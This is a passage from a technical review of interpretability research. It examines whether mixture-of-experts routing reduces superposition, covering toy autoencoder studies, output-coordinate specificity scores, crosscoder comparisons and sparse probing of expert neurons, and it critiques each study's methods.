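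The effect is large in this sweep because $k$ increases with the number of experts. Suppose every expert in every model holds exactly two features per dimension, so the packing is the same throughout.

| Model | True features per dimension | Score if $p_e$ is a selection probability | Score if $p_e$ is an average gate weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 experts, $k=1$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
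| 10 experts, $k=2$ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 experts, $k=5$ | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |

Under the second definition, the 10-expert model would be exactly on the line that marks monosemantic representation, and the 20-expert model well below it, even though every feature in both models shares its dimension with another feature. The formula alone could therefore explain why the score falls from 4 to 10 to 20 experts. For the trend to be real under this definition, the 10-expert score would have to be less than half the 4-expert score, and the 20-expert score less than a fifth of the 4-expert score.

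This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the dense model and the 4-expert model, because $k$ is 1 in both. That comparison is the strongest evidence in the sweep that the routed models represent fewer features per dimension, but it can't show whether that number keeps falling as more experts are added.

### Gradual changes in place of sharp ones

Elhage and colleagues mapped where dense toy models switch abruptly between arrangements as feature density and importance vary. They also calculated the loss of each possible arrangement directly. The boundaries are sharp because the arrangement with the lowest loss changes where two loss curves cross.

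Chaudhari and colleagues drew the same maps for individual experts. They tested two features with one dimension per expert, three features with one dimension, and three features with two dimensions. In each case, they increased the number of experts from one to the number of features and ran one expert per input. They trained ten models for every point on the map and kept the one with the lowest loss.

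The boundaries were sharp in all three set-ups with one expert, which is a dense model, but mostly disappeared with two or more. Some experts still resembled the dense model but changed more gradually, and the others had much less superposition. In the two-expert models, one expert tended to specialise in the most important feature. At feature sparsities from roughly 0.48 to 0.7, ignored, shared and dedicated features appeared together with no clear pattern. Chaudhari and colleagues infer that several arrangements have similar losses in this range, so training doesn't consistently settle on one.

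These experiments hold the active parameters fixed, so every added expert also adds stored dimensions. In the first set-up, two experts with one dimension each have room for both features. In the last, two experts with two dimensions each provide four dimensions for three features. Only the model with three features and two one-dimensional experts has fewer stored dimensions than features. It is also the one in which Chaudhari and colleagues still saw a mostly sharp boundary, within part of the sparsity range. Much of the drop in superposition may therefore come from the extra dimensions, as the 2022 argument predicts. The average loss fell as experts were added, but in the sweep with equal stored dimensions the routed models always had the higher loss.

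It is less certain that the sharp changes are absent. A routed model starts with a random division of the inputs among its experts, and what each expert should store depends on that division. If the best of ten models at one point on the map has a different division from the best model at the next point, a boundary that is sharp for any single division will look blurred. Chaudhari and colleagues found that the loss varied more between neighbouring points as they added experts, which they attribute to less stable training. Elhage and colleagues calculated the losses of the possible arrangements for the dense model. Doing the same for a routed model with a fixed division would distinguish a gradual change from a noisy one.

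The two sets of maps also define "importance" differently. Elhage and colleagues multiply a feature's error by its importance without changing the input, while Chaudhari and colleagues multiply the feature's value by its importance. A larger value also increases the feature's influence on the router, so moving across their map gradually changes which inputs an expert receives. This may contribute to the smoothness in the results for routed models, but it can't explain the dense results, where there is no router and the boundaries stayed sharp.

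### The router's starting weights

Chaudhari and colleagues next asked what makes an expert specialise. They call an expert specialised in a feature if it receives the inputs that contain only that feature and represents the feature with relatively little interference.

In the first experiment, three copies of a model with two features and three one-dimensional experts differed only in their initial weights. The copy that sent every input to one expert ended with a loss of 0.08. Another sent some of the inputs containing the first feature to a second expert and reached 0.04. The best copy reached 0.025 by using all three experts, one for inputs with only the first feature, one for inputs with only the second and one for inputs with both. Even in this copy, the expert for both features has only one dimension, so it must either drop one feature or blend the two into one number.

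We would expect differences like these if a top-1 router gets no training signal from the reconstruction error, because each copy then keeps the division it started with. The paper is unclear about whether training also used a load-balancing loss. It excludes one from the first experiments in its description of the toy model, includes one in the caption of the phase maps, and states in its list of limitations that the study used none.

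The next experiment sets the router's starting weights by hand, for 20 features and four experts with five dimensions each. In one version, each expert's score is the value of a single feature. Each expert then represented that feature monosemantically and no other. In a second version, which the paper calls ordered k-hot (the $k$ is unrelated to the number of active experts), the first expert's score is the sum of the five most important features, the next expert's score is the sum of the next five, and so on. The first expert represented four of its five features monosemantically, and the other three represented none of theirs that way. When the features were assigned to experts at random, each expert monosemantically represented only the one or few most important features in its group.

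The layer has 20 dimensions for 20 features, so each expert could have given each of its five features its own dimension. Most experts didn't, which suggests that having the router divide up the features isn't enough to ensure this. An expert also receives any other features active in the same input, and these compete for its dimensions.

Routing may not be why the most important features are stored cleanly. The caption for these runs gives $S=0.1$, which by the paper's definition means that each feature is active on 90% of inputs. Elhage and colleagues found that dense toy models also reserve their dimensions for the most important features when features are this common. If 0.1 is instead the density, as in the first 20-feature example, the features are too rare for this explanation to apply.

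When all features were equally important, every feature was in superposition and interference scores were high. The starting weights still had an effect, since the features that an expert initially occupied had interference scores averaging 1.03 standard deviations below the expert's mean. Routing helped most when some features were more important than others.

### One thousand experts

To see how common specialisation is, Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models, each with 100 features and ten experts of width 10, and examined all 1,000 experts. They ran the experiment once with Xavier initialisation, a standard way of drawing random starting weights, and once with k-hot starting weights.

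| Monosemantic features in the expert | Experts, Xavier | Experts, k-hot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | 335 |
| 1 | 387 | 382 |
| 2 | 138 | 227 |
| 3 | 13 | 47 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

Nearly half of the experts with Xavier initialisation, and a third of those with k-hot initialisation, had no monosemantic features. Adding up the rows gives 706 cases of an expert storing a feature monosemantically under Xavier, or about seven per model, and 1,014 under k-hot, or about ten per model. Each model has 100 dimensions for 100 features, so a dense layer of the same size could give every feature its own dimension. These routed layers did so for at most about a tenth of the features.

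The same tables show how often the router sends inputs to experts with exactly one monosemantic feature. Under k-hot initialisation, such an expert receives 10% of all inputs, 24% of inputs where its feature is active along with others, and 100% of inputs where only its feature is active. Under Xavier initialisation, these figures are 9.6%, 18% and 67%.

These figures suggest how routing could reduce superposition even when features are independent. If an expert handles 10% of all inputs but 24% of those containing a certain feature, the feature is about 2.4 times as common among its inputs as it is overall. The Xavier figures imply a factor of about 1.9. Dense toy models use less superposition for more common features, so an expert may give such a feature more space. Both figures are averages over experts with a monosemantic feature, so they can't show whether the inputs became concentrated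 before or after the feature became monosemantic.

The figures for inputs with several active features matter more for interpretation, because such inputs are the normal case in language. Even with k-hot weights, when an expert's one clean feature is active along with others, the input goes to a different expert 76% of the time. That other expert may store the feature in superposition or not at all, and a researcher who watched only the expert with the clean copy would miss these inputs.

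## Small models trained both with and without routing

The toy autoencoders had a single hidden layer, and their router received the features directly. Two other studies trained deeper networks with and without routing on the same data, and their routers received the outputs of earlier layers. Mankash and colleagues studied how mixed the output coordinates are. Chaudhari and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare the features that a dense and a routed language model represent. Neither study examined individual expert neurons, so the results concern other places where mixing could reappear.

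Mankash and colleagues also trained a third architecture, Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE). Its router works as usual and each selected expert reads the whole input vector, but an expert can write only to a fixed set of output coordinates that no other expert uses. Comparing MoWE with a standard MoE shows the effect of giving experts separate output coordinates, and the difference between the standard MoE and the dense model reflects both routing and the extra parameters.

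### A task with 32 known causes

In the first experiment, each example is generated from one of 32 hidden causes. Each cause has 18 bits in a 256-bit observation that turn on 85% of the time, and 8 bits in a 128-bit target that turn on 95% of the time. All other bits turn on 2% of the time. The model sees the observation and predicts the target, so it has to infer the cause, which is not labeled in the training data.

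All three models have four blocks and a residual stream with 128 coordinates. In the routed models, each block has 32 experts with 8 hidden units each and runs 4 of these experts. Each dense block has 32 hidden units, the same number that a routed block runs.

Each model predicted 97.8% of the target bits correctly and got the whole target right in 6.0% of examples. That 6.0% is about the best possible, because even a model that knew the cause could only guess that the cause's 8 bits are on and the other 120 are off. This guess is entirely right with probability $0.95^8\times0.98^{120}$, or 5.9%. All three models therefore infer the cause almost perfectly, so any differences inside them don't come from differences in task performance.

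The routers' choices clearly depended on the cause. Mankash and colleagues measured this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing the selected experts reduces uncertainty about the cause. If the 32 causes are equally common, the maximum is $\ln 32$, or 3.47 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The standard MoE averaged 2.97 nats over two training runs, and MoWE averaged 3.01. Knowing which experts the standard router selected leaves about as much uncertainty about the cause as there would be with 1.6 equally likely causes.

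An expert still serves four causes on average, even if the router always picks the same experts for the same cause, because four experts run for each of the 32 causes. The combination of experts can identify the cause even when no single expert does.

To measure mixing in the residual stream, Mankash and colleagues calculated the absolute correlation $a_{j,c}$ between coordinate $j$ and the presence of cause $c$. They divided these values by their total to get shares, and summarised the shares in two ways:

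$$p_{j,c}=\frac{a_{j,c}}{\sum_{c'}a_{j,c'}},\qquad \text{purity}(j)=\max_c p_{j,c},\qquad N_{\text{eff}}(j)=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_c p_{j,c}\ln p_{j,c}\Bigr).$$

Purity is the strongest cause's share. The effective cause count, $N_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of equally strong causes that would give the same spread. If four causes have equal shares and the rest have none, purity is 0.25 and the effective count is 4.

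When purity is computed from correlations, however, even a coordinate that responds to only one cause can't reach 1. Each example contains exactly one of 32 equally common causes, so a coordinate's correlations with them add up to zero. The positive and negative correlations therefore have the same total size, and no single cause can account for more than half of the absolute sum. A coordinate that responds to only one cause has a purity of 0.5 and an effective count of about 11. These scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging how clean any one model is.

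MoWE had higher purity and fewer effective causes, both for single coordinates and for each expert's group of four coordinates. Mankash and colleagues also set one group at a time to zero and recorded how much the prediction loss rose for each cause. Removing a MoWE group affected a narrower set of causes than removing a group of the same size from the standard MoE.

The mixing in the standard MoE need not be superposition, because 128 coordinates are more than enough to represent 32 causes without it. Another measure suggests that the experts interfered little. Mankash and colleagues averaged the dot product of each pair of experts' outputs over examples, then compared the size of that average with the experts' dot products with themselves. The result was 0.0096, about a tenth of the maximum of 3/32, or 0.094, possible with 4 of 32 experts active. Positive and negative overlaps can cancel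 in the average, so the actual overlap may be higher. The experts seem to have written in nearly perpendicular directions that didn't line up with the coordinates, as in the 45-degree rotation described earlier.

### Reconstructing clusters of features

An appendix describes a task closer to the case where features occur in bundles. The input has 128 binary features in eight clusters of 16. One cluster is active in each example, and each of its features turns on with a probability that the experimenters vary. The features in the other seven clusters each turn on 1% of the time. The models must reproduce the whole input, and the routed ones run two of eight experts per block.

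| Probability within the active cluster | Dense, exact matches | Standard MoE, exact matches | MoWE, exact matches | Overlap between standard experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90.0% | 93.7% | 95.9% | 0.047 |
| 0.4 | 87.0% | 92.1% | 93.9% | 0.043 |
| 0.6 | 85.5% | 91.6% | 93.6% | 0.035 |
| 0.8 | 84.7% | 91.3% | 90.5% | 0.031 |
| 1.0 | 84.0% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 0.020 |

The standard MoE reconstructed more inputs exactly than the dense model did, except when all 16 features in a cluster always occurred together. As the clusters became tighter, the overlap between its experts fell steadily from 38% to 16% of the maximum possible value, which is 1/8 here. The residual stream in these models has 128 coordinates for 128 features, so it can represent them all without superposition.

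A model can reconstruct its inputs well without experts that match the clusters. Mankash and colleagues trained MoWE on a version with 16 clusters and varied the load-balancing loss. Without that loss, the model reconstructed 97.3% of inputs exactly, but the mutual information between its routing and the active cluster was only 0.009 nats out of a possible 2.77. It used about two experts for any given cluster, so nearly all inputs must have gone to the same two. A weak load-balancing loss, with a coefficient of 0.0001, raised the mutual information to 1.56 nats and barely changed accuracy. Raising the coefficient to 0.05 reduced the mutual information to 0.31 nats, because the router spread each cluster over about 12 experts.

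### Output coordinates in 19-layer language models

Mankash and colleagues then trained 19-layer language models on 10 billion tokens, half scientific text and half source code. The standard MoE, described earlier, and MoWE both run 38 of 768 experts per layer. With so many experts, the router accounts for about 46% of the multiplications in a standard MoE layer, so that layer has only 304 active hidden units, compared with 455 in the dense model, for about the same total computation.

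They measured how easily someone could describe each output coordinate. For each coordinate, they took 1,024 text sequences that the models had not seen and found the token in each sequence where the coordinate's value was highest. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote a short description from the 20 passages with the highest values and then rated from 0 to 10 how well the description fitted the next 20. The average rating divided by ten is the description score $r$.

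A vague description such as "computer code" could score well for many coordinates. Mankash and colleagues therefore rated the same passages against a description of a different coordinate from the same layer, which gives a borrowed score $q$. They define specificity as

$$\text{specificity}=\frac{r-q}{1-q}.$$

Specificity is 0 if a coordinate's own description fits it no better than another coordinate's does, and 1 if its own description fits perfectly. For the dense model, $r$ is 0.573 and $q$ is 0.317, so specificity is (0.573 − 0.317)/(1 − 0.317), or 0.375.

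| Model | Total parameters | Evaluation loss | Description score | Borrowed score | Specificity | Specificity after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 2.452 | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard MoE | 363.7 million | 2.220 | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| MoWE | 274.2 million | 2.417 | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

The evaluation losses in the table correspond to a geometric mean probability for the correct next token of 8.6% for the dense model, 10.9% for the standard MoE and 8.9% for MoWE. The standard MoE predicted best and had the least specific output coordinates. Its specificity was 0.107 lower than the dense model's (95% confidence interval 0.031 to 0.184).

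The standard MoE's low score mostly reflects many coordinates having the same broad preference, and is not evidence that each coordinate mixes more concepts. The descriptions of its coordinates fitted those coordinates better than the other two models' descriptions fitted theirs, but they also fitted other coordinates. Code appeared in 56% of the top passages for its coordinates, and pairs of coordinates shared about 10% of their top sequences on average. A coordinate that responds to code in general is broad but not necessarily polysemantic.

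A smaller experiment gives better evidence of mixing. Mankash and colleagues trained 10-layer models on scientific text only and scored descriptions of 100 coordinates from one layer of each. The standard MoE scored 0.262 and the dense model 0.427, while borrowed descriptions scored below 0.09 in both. The MoE's coordinates were therefore harder to describe, as we would expect if they respond to unrelated things.

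### Rotated axes and sparse autoencoders

The last column of the first language-model table shows a control for the choice of axes. Mankash and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to the layer output and scored the new axes the same way. The rotation changes what a single axis measures but loses no information.

Rotation made no difference to the dense model's score and no clear difference to the standard MoE's. In both models, an output coordinate is about as easy to describe as a random direction, which makes sense for a space with no privileged basis. The gap between the two models persists after rotation, so poor alignment with the coordinates can't explain most of it. The gap may exist because a few strong patterns, such as the difference between code and prose, dominate the standard MoE's output and appear in almost every direction.

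MoWE's specificity fell from 0.523 to 0.384 after rotation, close to the dense model's level, so its advantage depends on the coordinates. Mankash and colleagues attribute this advantage to the private output coordinates. But each MoWE expert in these models writes a single number, so at most 38 of the 768 output coordinates are non-zero for any token. A coordinate that is zero 95% of the time may be easier to describe for that reason alone. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) found that wider and sparser feed-forward layers had more interpretable neurons in small transformers trained on chess games. Testing a language model with sparse outputs but no private coordinates would help separate the two effects.

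Mankash and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the layer outputs of the dense model and MoWE. Each SAE has 12,288 latents and keeps 38 active. Specificity was 0.489 for the dense model's latents and 0.556 for MoWE's. The MoWE coordinates scored about as well as the dense model's SAE latents without any extra training (the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.002 to 0.070).

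The MoWE SAE's inputs were easier to reconstruct. Each input has at most 38 non-zero numbers and the SAE can use 38 latents, so it could come close to copying the coordinates one by one. It left 0.3% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.2% for the dense SAE. Both scores also exclude dead latents, which made up 52% of the latents in the dense SAE and 70% in the MoWE SAE.

Mankash and colleagues didn't train an SAE on the standard MoE's output, so the most useful comparison for the effect of routing is missing. If that SAE's latents had scored as well as the dense model's, this would have suggested that routing leaves the features separable but not aligned with the coordinates. Low scores would have suggested more serious mixing.

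All the specificity scores for the 19-layer models come from one trained copy of each architecture. The confidence intervals account for the choice of layers and coordinates, but not for differences between training runs. Those differences can be considerable. The two standard MoE runs, for example, had best training losses of 2.167 and 2.230. The scoring also uses only the highest values of each coordinate, so it misses whatever makes a coordinate negative or moderately positive.

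The standard MoE also has 3.5 times as many parameters as the dense model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of routing. Its experts have only 8 hidden units each, and wider experts might produce outputs that are easier or harder to describe.

### Why clean neurons can produce mixed outputs

The standard MoE's low specificity is compatible with the prediction that routing makes neurons more monosemantic. Suppose one expert has a neuron that responds only to French text, and another has one that responds only to arithmetic. The French neuron writes (1, 1) to a two-coordinate output, and the arithmetic neuron writes (1, −1). Each coordinate then responds to both French and arithmetic, even though both neurons are monosemantic. A later layer can still recover each feature exactly by adding the coordinates for French and subtracting them for arithmetic.

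Routing can also lead to real superposition in the output. A layer of the standard 19-layer MoE stores 6,144 expert neurons, each with its own output direction, but has only 768 output coordinates. If these directions had unit length, the bound on squared overlaps would put their average interference at 6,144/768 − 1 = 7 or more. The dense layer has 455 neurons writing to 768 coordinates, so its output directions could all be perpendicular.

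Only 304 of the expert neurons run on any one token, few enough that their output directions need not overlap. Training would have to arrange the directions so that neurons with overlapping outputs rarely run on the same token. If it doesn't, giving each feature its own neuron reduces mixing in the hidden units but increases it in the output. Mankash and colleagues cite evidence that expert neurons can be less polysemantic than dense ones, which is compatible with their own results for output coordinates.

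### What a crosscoder compares

The crosscoder study looked for features without assuming that they line up with coordinates. A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced, is a sparse autoencoder trained on several sets of activations at once. To compare models A and B, it reads both models' activations for the same text, computes one shared list of latent activations $f_i$, and rebuilds each model's activations with separate directions:

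$$\hat x^A=\sum_i f_i\,d_i^A,\qquad \hat x^B=\sum_i f_i\,d_i^B.$$

If a latent's direction vector is long in one model and close to zero in the other, only the first model appears to have that feature. A feature counts as shared if both models use it on the same inputs, even if its direction differs between them.

Chaudhari and colleagues trained a dense and a routed language model, each with five layers and the same number of active parameters. The data were about a billion tokens, split equally between scientific papers, code and simple English stories. They then trained a crosscoder on the outputs of the third layer and sorted its latents by relative length:

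$$\Delta_i=\frac12\left(\frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{dense}}\rVert-\lVert d_i^{\text{MoE}}\rVert}{\max\bigl(\lVert d_i^{\text{dense}}\rVert,\lVert d_i^{\text{MoE}}\rVert\bigr)}+1\right).$$

A value of 0 means only the routed model uses the latent, 1 means only the dense model does, and 0.5 means both directions are equally long. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the activations. Of its 23,076 classified latents, 910 were exclusive to the routed model (below 0.3), 3,226 were exclusive to the dense model (above 0.7) and 18,940 were shared.

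"Exclusive" is a loose term here, because a $\Delta$ of 0.3 means that the dense direction is 60% as long as the routed one, and the dense model could still be using the latent a good deal. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) sets the limits at 0.1 and 0.9, which allow the shorter direction to be at most 20% as long as the other. That paper compared a base model with its chat version, and the latents fell into three separate groups. Chaudhari and colleagues found no such clear grouping, so their counts depend heavily on where they set the limits.

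The counts also depend on the scale of each model's activations. If the dense model's activations were 1.7 times as large, a feature that mattered equally in both models would have a direction 1.7 times as long in the dense model and would count as exclusive to it. Minder and colleagues saw a milder shift of this kind because their chat model had larger activations. Chaudhari and colleagues don't report rescaling the activations to rule out this effect.

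Some evidence supports taking the direction of the difference seriously. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues tested crosscoders on artificial data with known features and found that the numbers of exclusive latents for the two models followed the true proportions. But these tests don't show what happens when the two sets of activations differ in scale, or when the models were trained separately and have different architectures.

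### Poorly aligned shared features

Chaudhari and colleagues first trained a standard crosscoder, which classified many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine near zero. They concluded that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models share. The cosines alone don't show this, because there is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same coordinate system, and unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, simulate this difference in coordinates in their artificial data by randomly transforming one model's feature directions, including those of the features that both models share.

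To reduce the supposed overestimate, Chaudhari and colleagues used a method from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. It reserves some latents as shared, forces them to have the same direction in both models, and gives them a weaker sparsity penalty. The method was designed to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version, where it is reasonable to assume that the directions are equal. In separately trained models the directions may differ, but the method still forces them to be equal. Chaudhari and colleagues also had to set the penalty for reserved latents at about 0.7 times the normal one, rather than the recommended 0.1 to 0.2, because the lower values gave poor reconstructions.

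The reserved latents had nearly identical directions in both models, as the method requires. Many of the other shared latents were poorly aligned, and some pointed in nearly opposite directions in the two models, with a cosine of about −1, which is very unlikely to happen by chance in a high-dimensional space.

The forced equality could produce such opposites. Suppose a feature has direction $a$ in the dense model and $b$ in the routed one. A reserved latent can write $s=(a+b)/2$ to both models. A second latent can write $t=(a-b)/2$ to the dense model and $-t$ to the routed one, which gives $s+t=a$ and $s-t=b$. Its two directions have equal length, so it counts as shared, but it only corrects the first latent. If this happened often, the 18,940 shared latents would include many that are not separate features.

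Jiralerspong and Bricken propose a crosscoder design better suited to comparing different architectures. It reserves separate groups of latents for each model and lets the shared latents have different directions in each. On artificial data, it found more of the truly exclusive features than either a standard crosscoder or one that forces shared latents to have the same direction, though usually with more false positives. They also check latents from real models by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, using it to transfer a latent's direction, and testing whether that direction changes the second model's behaviour in a similar way. Applying a similar check to the 910 and 3,226 exclusive latents would show how many have no counterpart in the other model.

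### Fewer features that are active more often

Chaudhari and colleagues interpret the small number of exclusive latents in the routed model as a sign of specialisation. They describe its representations as more focused and the dense model's as broader and more general-purpose. But their measurements of how often the latents are active are hard to reconcile with this interpretation. Latents exclusive to the routed model were active more often than shared ones, while latents exclusive to the dense model were active less often. A feature for a narrow concept should rarely be active, so by this measure the dense model's exclusive features are more specialised.

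A latent that is often active could have a single meaning or combine several unrelated features. Code makes up a third of the training data, for example, so a latent that only represents code would be active on much of it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents in their language models were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many seemed polysemantic. They attribute this to competition for a limited number of latents. A shared latent reduces the error for two models at once, so an exclusive latent has to account for more of one model's activity to be worth including. In their artificial data, exclusive latents were more active than shared ones with 1,024 latents for 700 features, but not with 4,096 latents for 450 features.

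If competition had this effect on the routed model's exclusive latents, each could represent several features, and 910 would be an undercount. But the same competition should have made the dense model's exclusive latents more active, and the opposite happened. The reserved shared latents were meant to reduce this competition, and they may have done so more for one model than for the other. Reading the texts that activate each latent would help distinguish a few broad features from mixtures of narrow ones, but Chaudhari and colleagues left that analysis to future work.

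## Probing single neurons in released language models

Mankash and colleagues and the crosscoder study examined what whole layers write to the residual stream, whereas Herbst and colleagues examined individual expert neurons in released language models. For nearly all the concepts they tested, such as "this token is a verb", the best neuron in a routed model predicted the concept better than the best neuron in a dense one.

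### How sparse probing works

The method comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Researchers choose a concept and label a set of tokens as having it ($y=1$) or not ($y=0$). They run the text through the model and record the activation $a_j$ of every neuron $j$ in a layer or expert. They then rank the neurons by how much their average activation differs between the two groups:

$$\delta_j=\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[a_j\mid y=1]-\mathbb{E}[a_j\mid y=0]\,\bigr|.$$

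They keep the $q$ neurons with the largest differences and train a logistic regression on them. This simple classifier takes a weighted sum of the activations and outputs "yes" if the sum is above a threshold. Finally, they test it on tokens that weren't used in training.

The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of positive tokens that the classifier finds):

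$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

A probe that finds 90 of 100 verbs and wrongly flags 30 other tokens has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.82.

Repeating the procedure for several values of $q$ shows how widely the concept is spread across neurons. If one neuron predicts the concept as well as 64 do, that neuron carries most of the information. If the score starts low and rises as $q$ grows, the information is spread over several neurons.

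The ranking uses raw activations, so it can pick the wrong neuron. Suppose one neuron averages 10 on verbs and 8 on other tokens, with a wide spread in both groups, while another is always 1 on verbs and 0 elsewhere. The second neuron is a perfect verb detector, but the first has the larger difference in means, so it is the only one the probe uses at $q=1$.

### Why a high score doesn't prove that a neuron is dedicated

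A high F1 at $q=1$ means one neuron separates most tokens with the concept from most of the others in the test. A neuron dedicated to the concept would produce this result, but a polysemantic neuron can also produce it if the test contains few examples of the other things it responds to.

A neuron's precision in detecting a concept depends heavily on how common the concept is. Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of tokens with the concept and 5% of tokens without it. In a test with equal numbers of both, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.95. If only 1% of tokens in ordinary text have the concept, the same neuron's precision is 0.0095/(0.0095 + 0.0495), or 16%, so about five out of six of its activations are on tokens without the concept.

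*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes real cases of this in Pythia, a family of dense language models. In one experiment, many single neurons almost perfectly separated a compound word, such as "prime factors", from other phrases containing just one of its two words. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for a large variety of unrelated phrases. Another neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for scientific paper titles, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section headings, so this neuron seems to represent a broader concept than the one tested.

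A low score at $q=1$ is ambiguous too. Large models may have separate neurons for the different reasons a word is in all capitals, such as abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet. Suppose three neurons each perfectly detect a different one of these, and each kind makes up a third of the all-capitals tokens. A probe for "all capitals" then has an F1 of 0.5 with one neuron, 0.8 with two and 1.0 with all three. The score rises with $q$ just as it would if the model had spread the concept over polysemantic neurons, even though each neuron has one clear meaning.

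### Twelve models and 58 concepts

Herbst and colleagues compared six routed models with dense models that had roughly the same number of active parameters. They used Llama-3.2-3B in two of these comparisons and added another dense model, OLMo-7B, to check whether extra parameters explain the results.

| Routed model | Experts $E$ | Active $k$ | Expert width $m$ | Dense partner | Dense layer width |
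|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 1,024 | OLMo-1B | 8,192 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 768 | Qwen3-4B | 9,728 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 65 | 4 | 1,536 | Llama-3.2-3B | 8,192 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 66 | 6 | 1,536 | Llama-3.2-3B | 8,192 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 2,880 | Ministral-3-3B | 9,216 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 14,336 | pythia-12b | 20,480 |

The expert count for GLM includes one shared expert, and the count for ERNIE includes two. Shared experts run on every token. The OLMo and Qwen pairs are the only ones in which both models come from the same family.

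The 58 concepts fall into four categories. Sixteen are parts of speech, such as nouns and determiners, and twelve are elements of LaTeX, the typesetting language for scientific papers, such as subscripts and numerators. Twenty are elements of code, such as loops and function calls. The other ten describe the characters in a token, such as whether it contains a digit. The part-of-speech labels came from existing annotations, and the rest came from text-matching rules.

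For each concept, Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. In the routed models, they tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. They trained the probes on 75% of the tokens and tested them on the rest, for $q$ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. For every concept and value of $q$, they kept the score of the best layer in a dense model and of the best expert in a routed one. This favours the routed models because they have many more candidates.

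### How large the difference is

The routed model had the higher average F1 in all six pairs. The gap was widest at $q=1$ and narrowed as the probes used more neurons. Routed models often scored almost as well with one neuron as with many, while the dense models needed several neurons to reach similar scores. Scores also varied less between concepts in the routed models, and the dense models had no good neuron for some concepts.

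Herbst and colleagues plot the averages as curves without listing the values, but the axis ranges give an upper bound on the gap. The axis runs from 0.80 to 1.00 for the pairs with OLMoE, Qwen3, GLM and Mixtral, so their average gap at $q=1$ is at most about 0.20. It runs from 0.85 to 1.00 for the pairs with ERNIE and gpt-oss, so their average gap is at most about 0.15. In a plot of the routed models alone, the axis runs from 0.90 to 1.00, so their averages are roughly 0.90 or above even with one neuron.

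The dense averages must also be around 0.80 or higher, so the typical dense model already had a fairly good single neuron for the average concept. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.80 means that one in five "yes" answers is wrong and the probe misses one in five positive tokens. At 0.95, both error rates are one in twenty. The improvement is one of degree, though it is substantial for someone reading individual neurons.

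The advantage held in all four categories. Herbst and colleagues compared each concept's score in the routed model with its score in the dense partner, and nearly every concept scored higher in the routed model. Scores for individual concepts ranged from about 0.6 to 1.0. A probe that answers "yes" to every token has an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test, so the probes for the worst concepts did no better than guessing.

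These 58 results are not independent, because some of the concepts overlap. A token in a numerator is also inside a fraction and inside mathematical notation, and a token in capitals also contains a capital and starts with one. A neuron that responds to capital letters could do reasonably well on all three capitalisation concepts. The study also scores each concept separately, so it does not show whether the best neuron for one concept responds to unrelated ones. Testing each best neuron on the other 57 concepts would directly check for polysemanticity, and the data already exist.

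The choice of concepts may also matter. Most of the 58 concepts are common in the text where they occur, and in toy models the features that get their own dimensions are the common and important ones. The list contains no facts about people or places and no compound words, for which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found its clearest evidence of superposition. If routing gives rare features their own neurons, as Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022, a test on rare phrases would provide better evidence of this.

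### How the router changes the test

Testing an expert only on the tokens it receives makes sense because its neurons don't run on the others, but it also changes what is being tested. A dense neuron has to detect a concept among all tokens, while an expert neuron only has to detect it among the tokens the router has already selected.

In the example of words in capitals, suppose one expert receives only code. The neuron for constants now fires on every capitalised token in the test, so its F1 rises from 0.5 to 1.0, even though the neuron is the same as in the dense layer. Probing the dense model on the same subset of tokens would show how much of the gap comes from the easier test.

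The filter can also upset the balance between positive and negative tokens. Herbst and colleagues describe balancing the 5,000 tokens before the filter and mention no rebalancing afterwards. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are verbs, a probe that ignores the neurons and always predicts "verb" has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. The router's separation of verbs is a kind of specialisation, but the probe's score is not evidence about the expert's neurons.

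Experts are also tested on fewer tokens. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives 8/128 of the 5,000 tokens, or about 312, and about 78 of those are used for testing. Suppose one of its neurons responds to a tested concept and to ten unrelated phrases, each making up one token in 10,000. If the router sends the phrases to this expert at the average rate, there is an 86% chance that none of the ten appears among the roughly 156 negative tokens in its sample, so the neuron would look perfectly monosemantic in most such tests.

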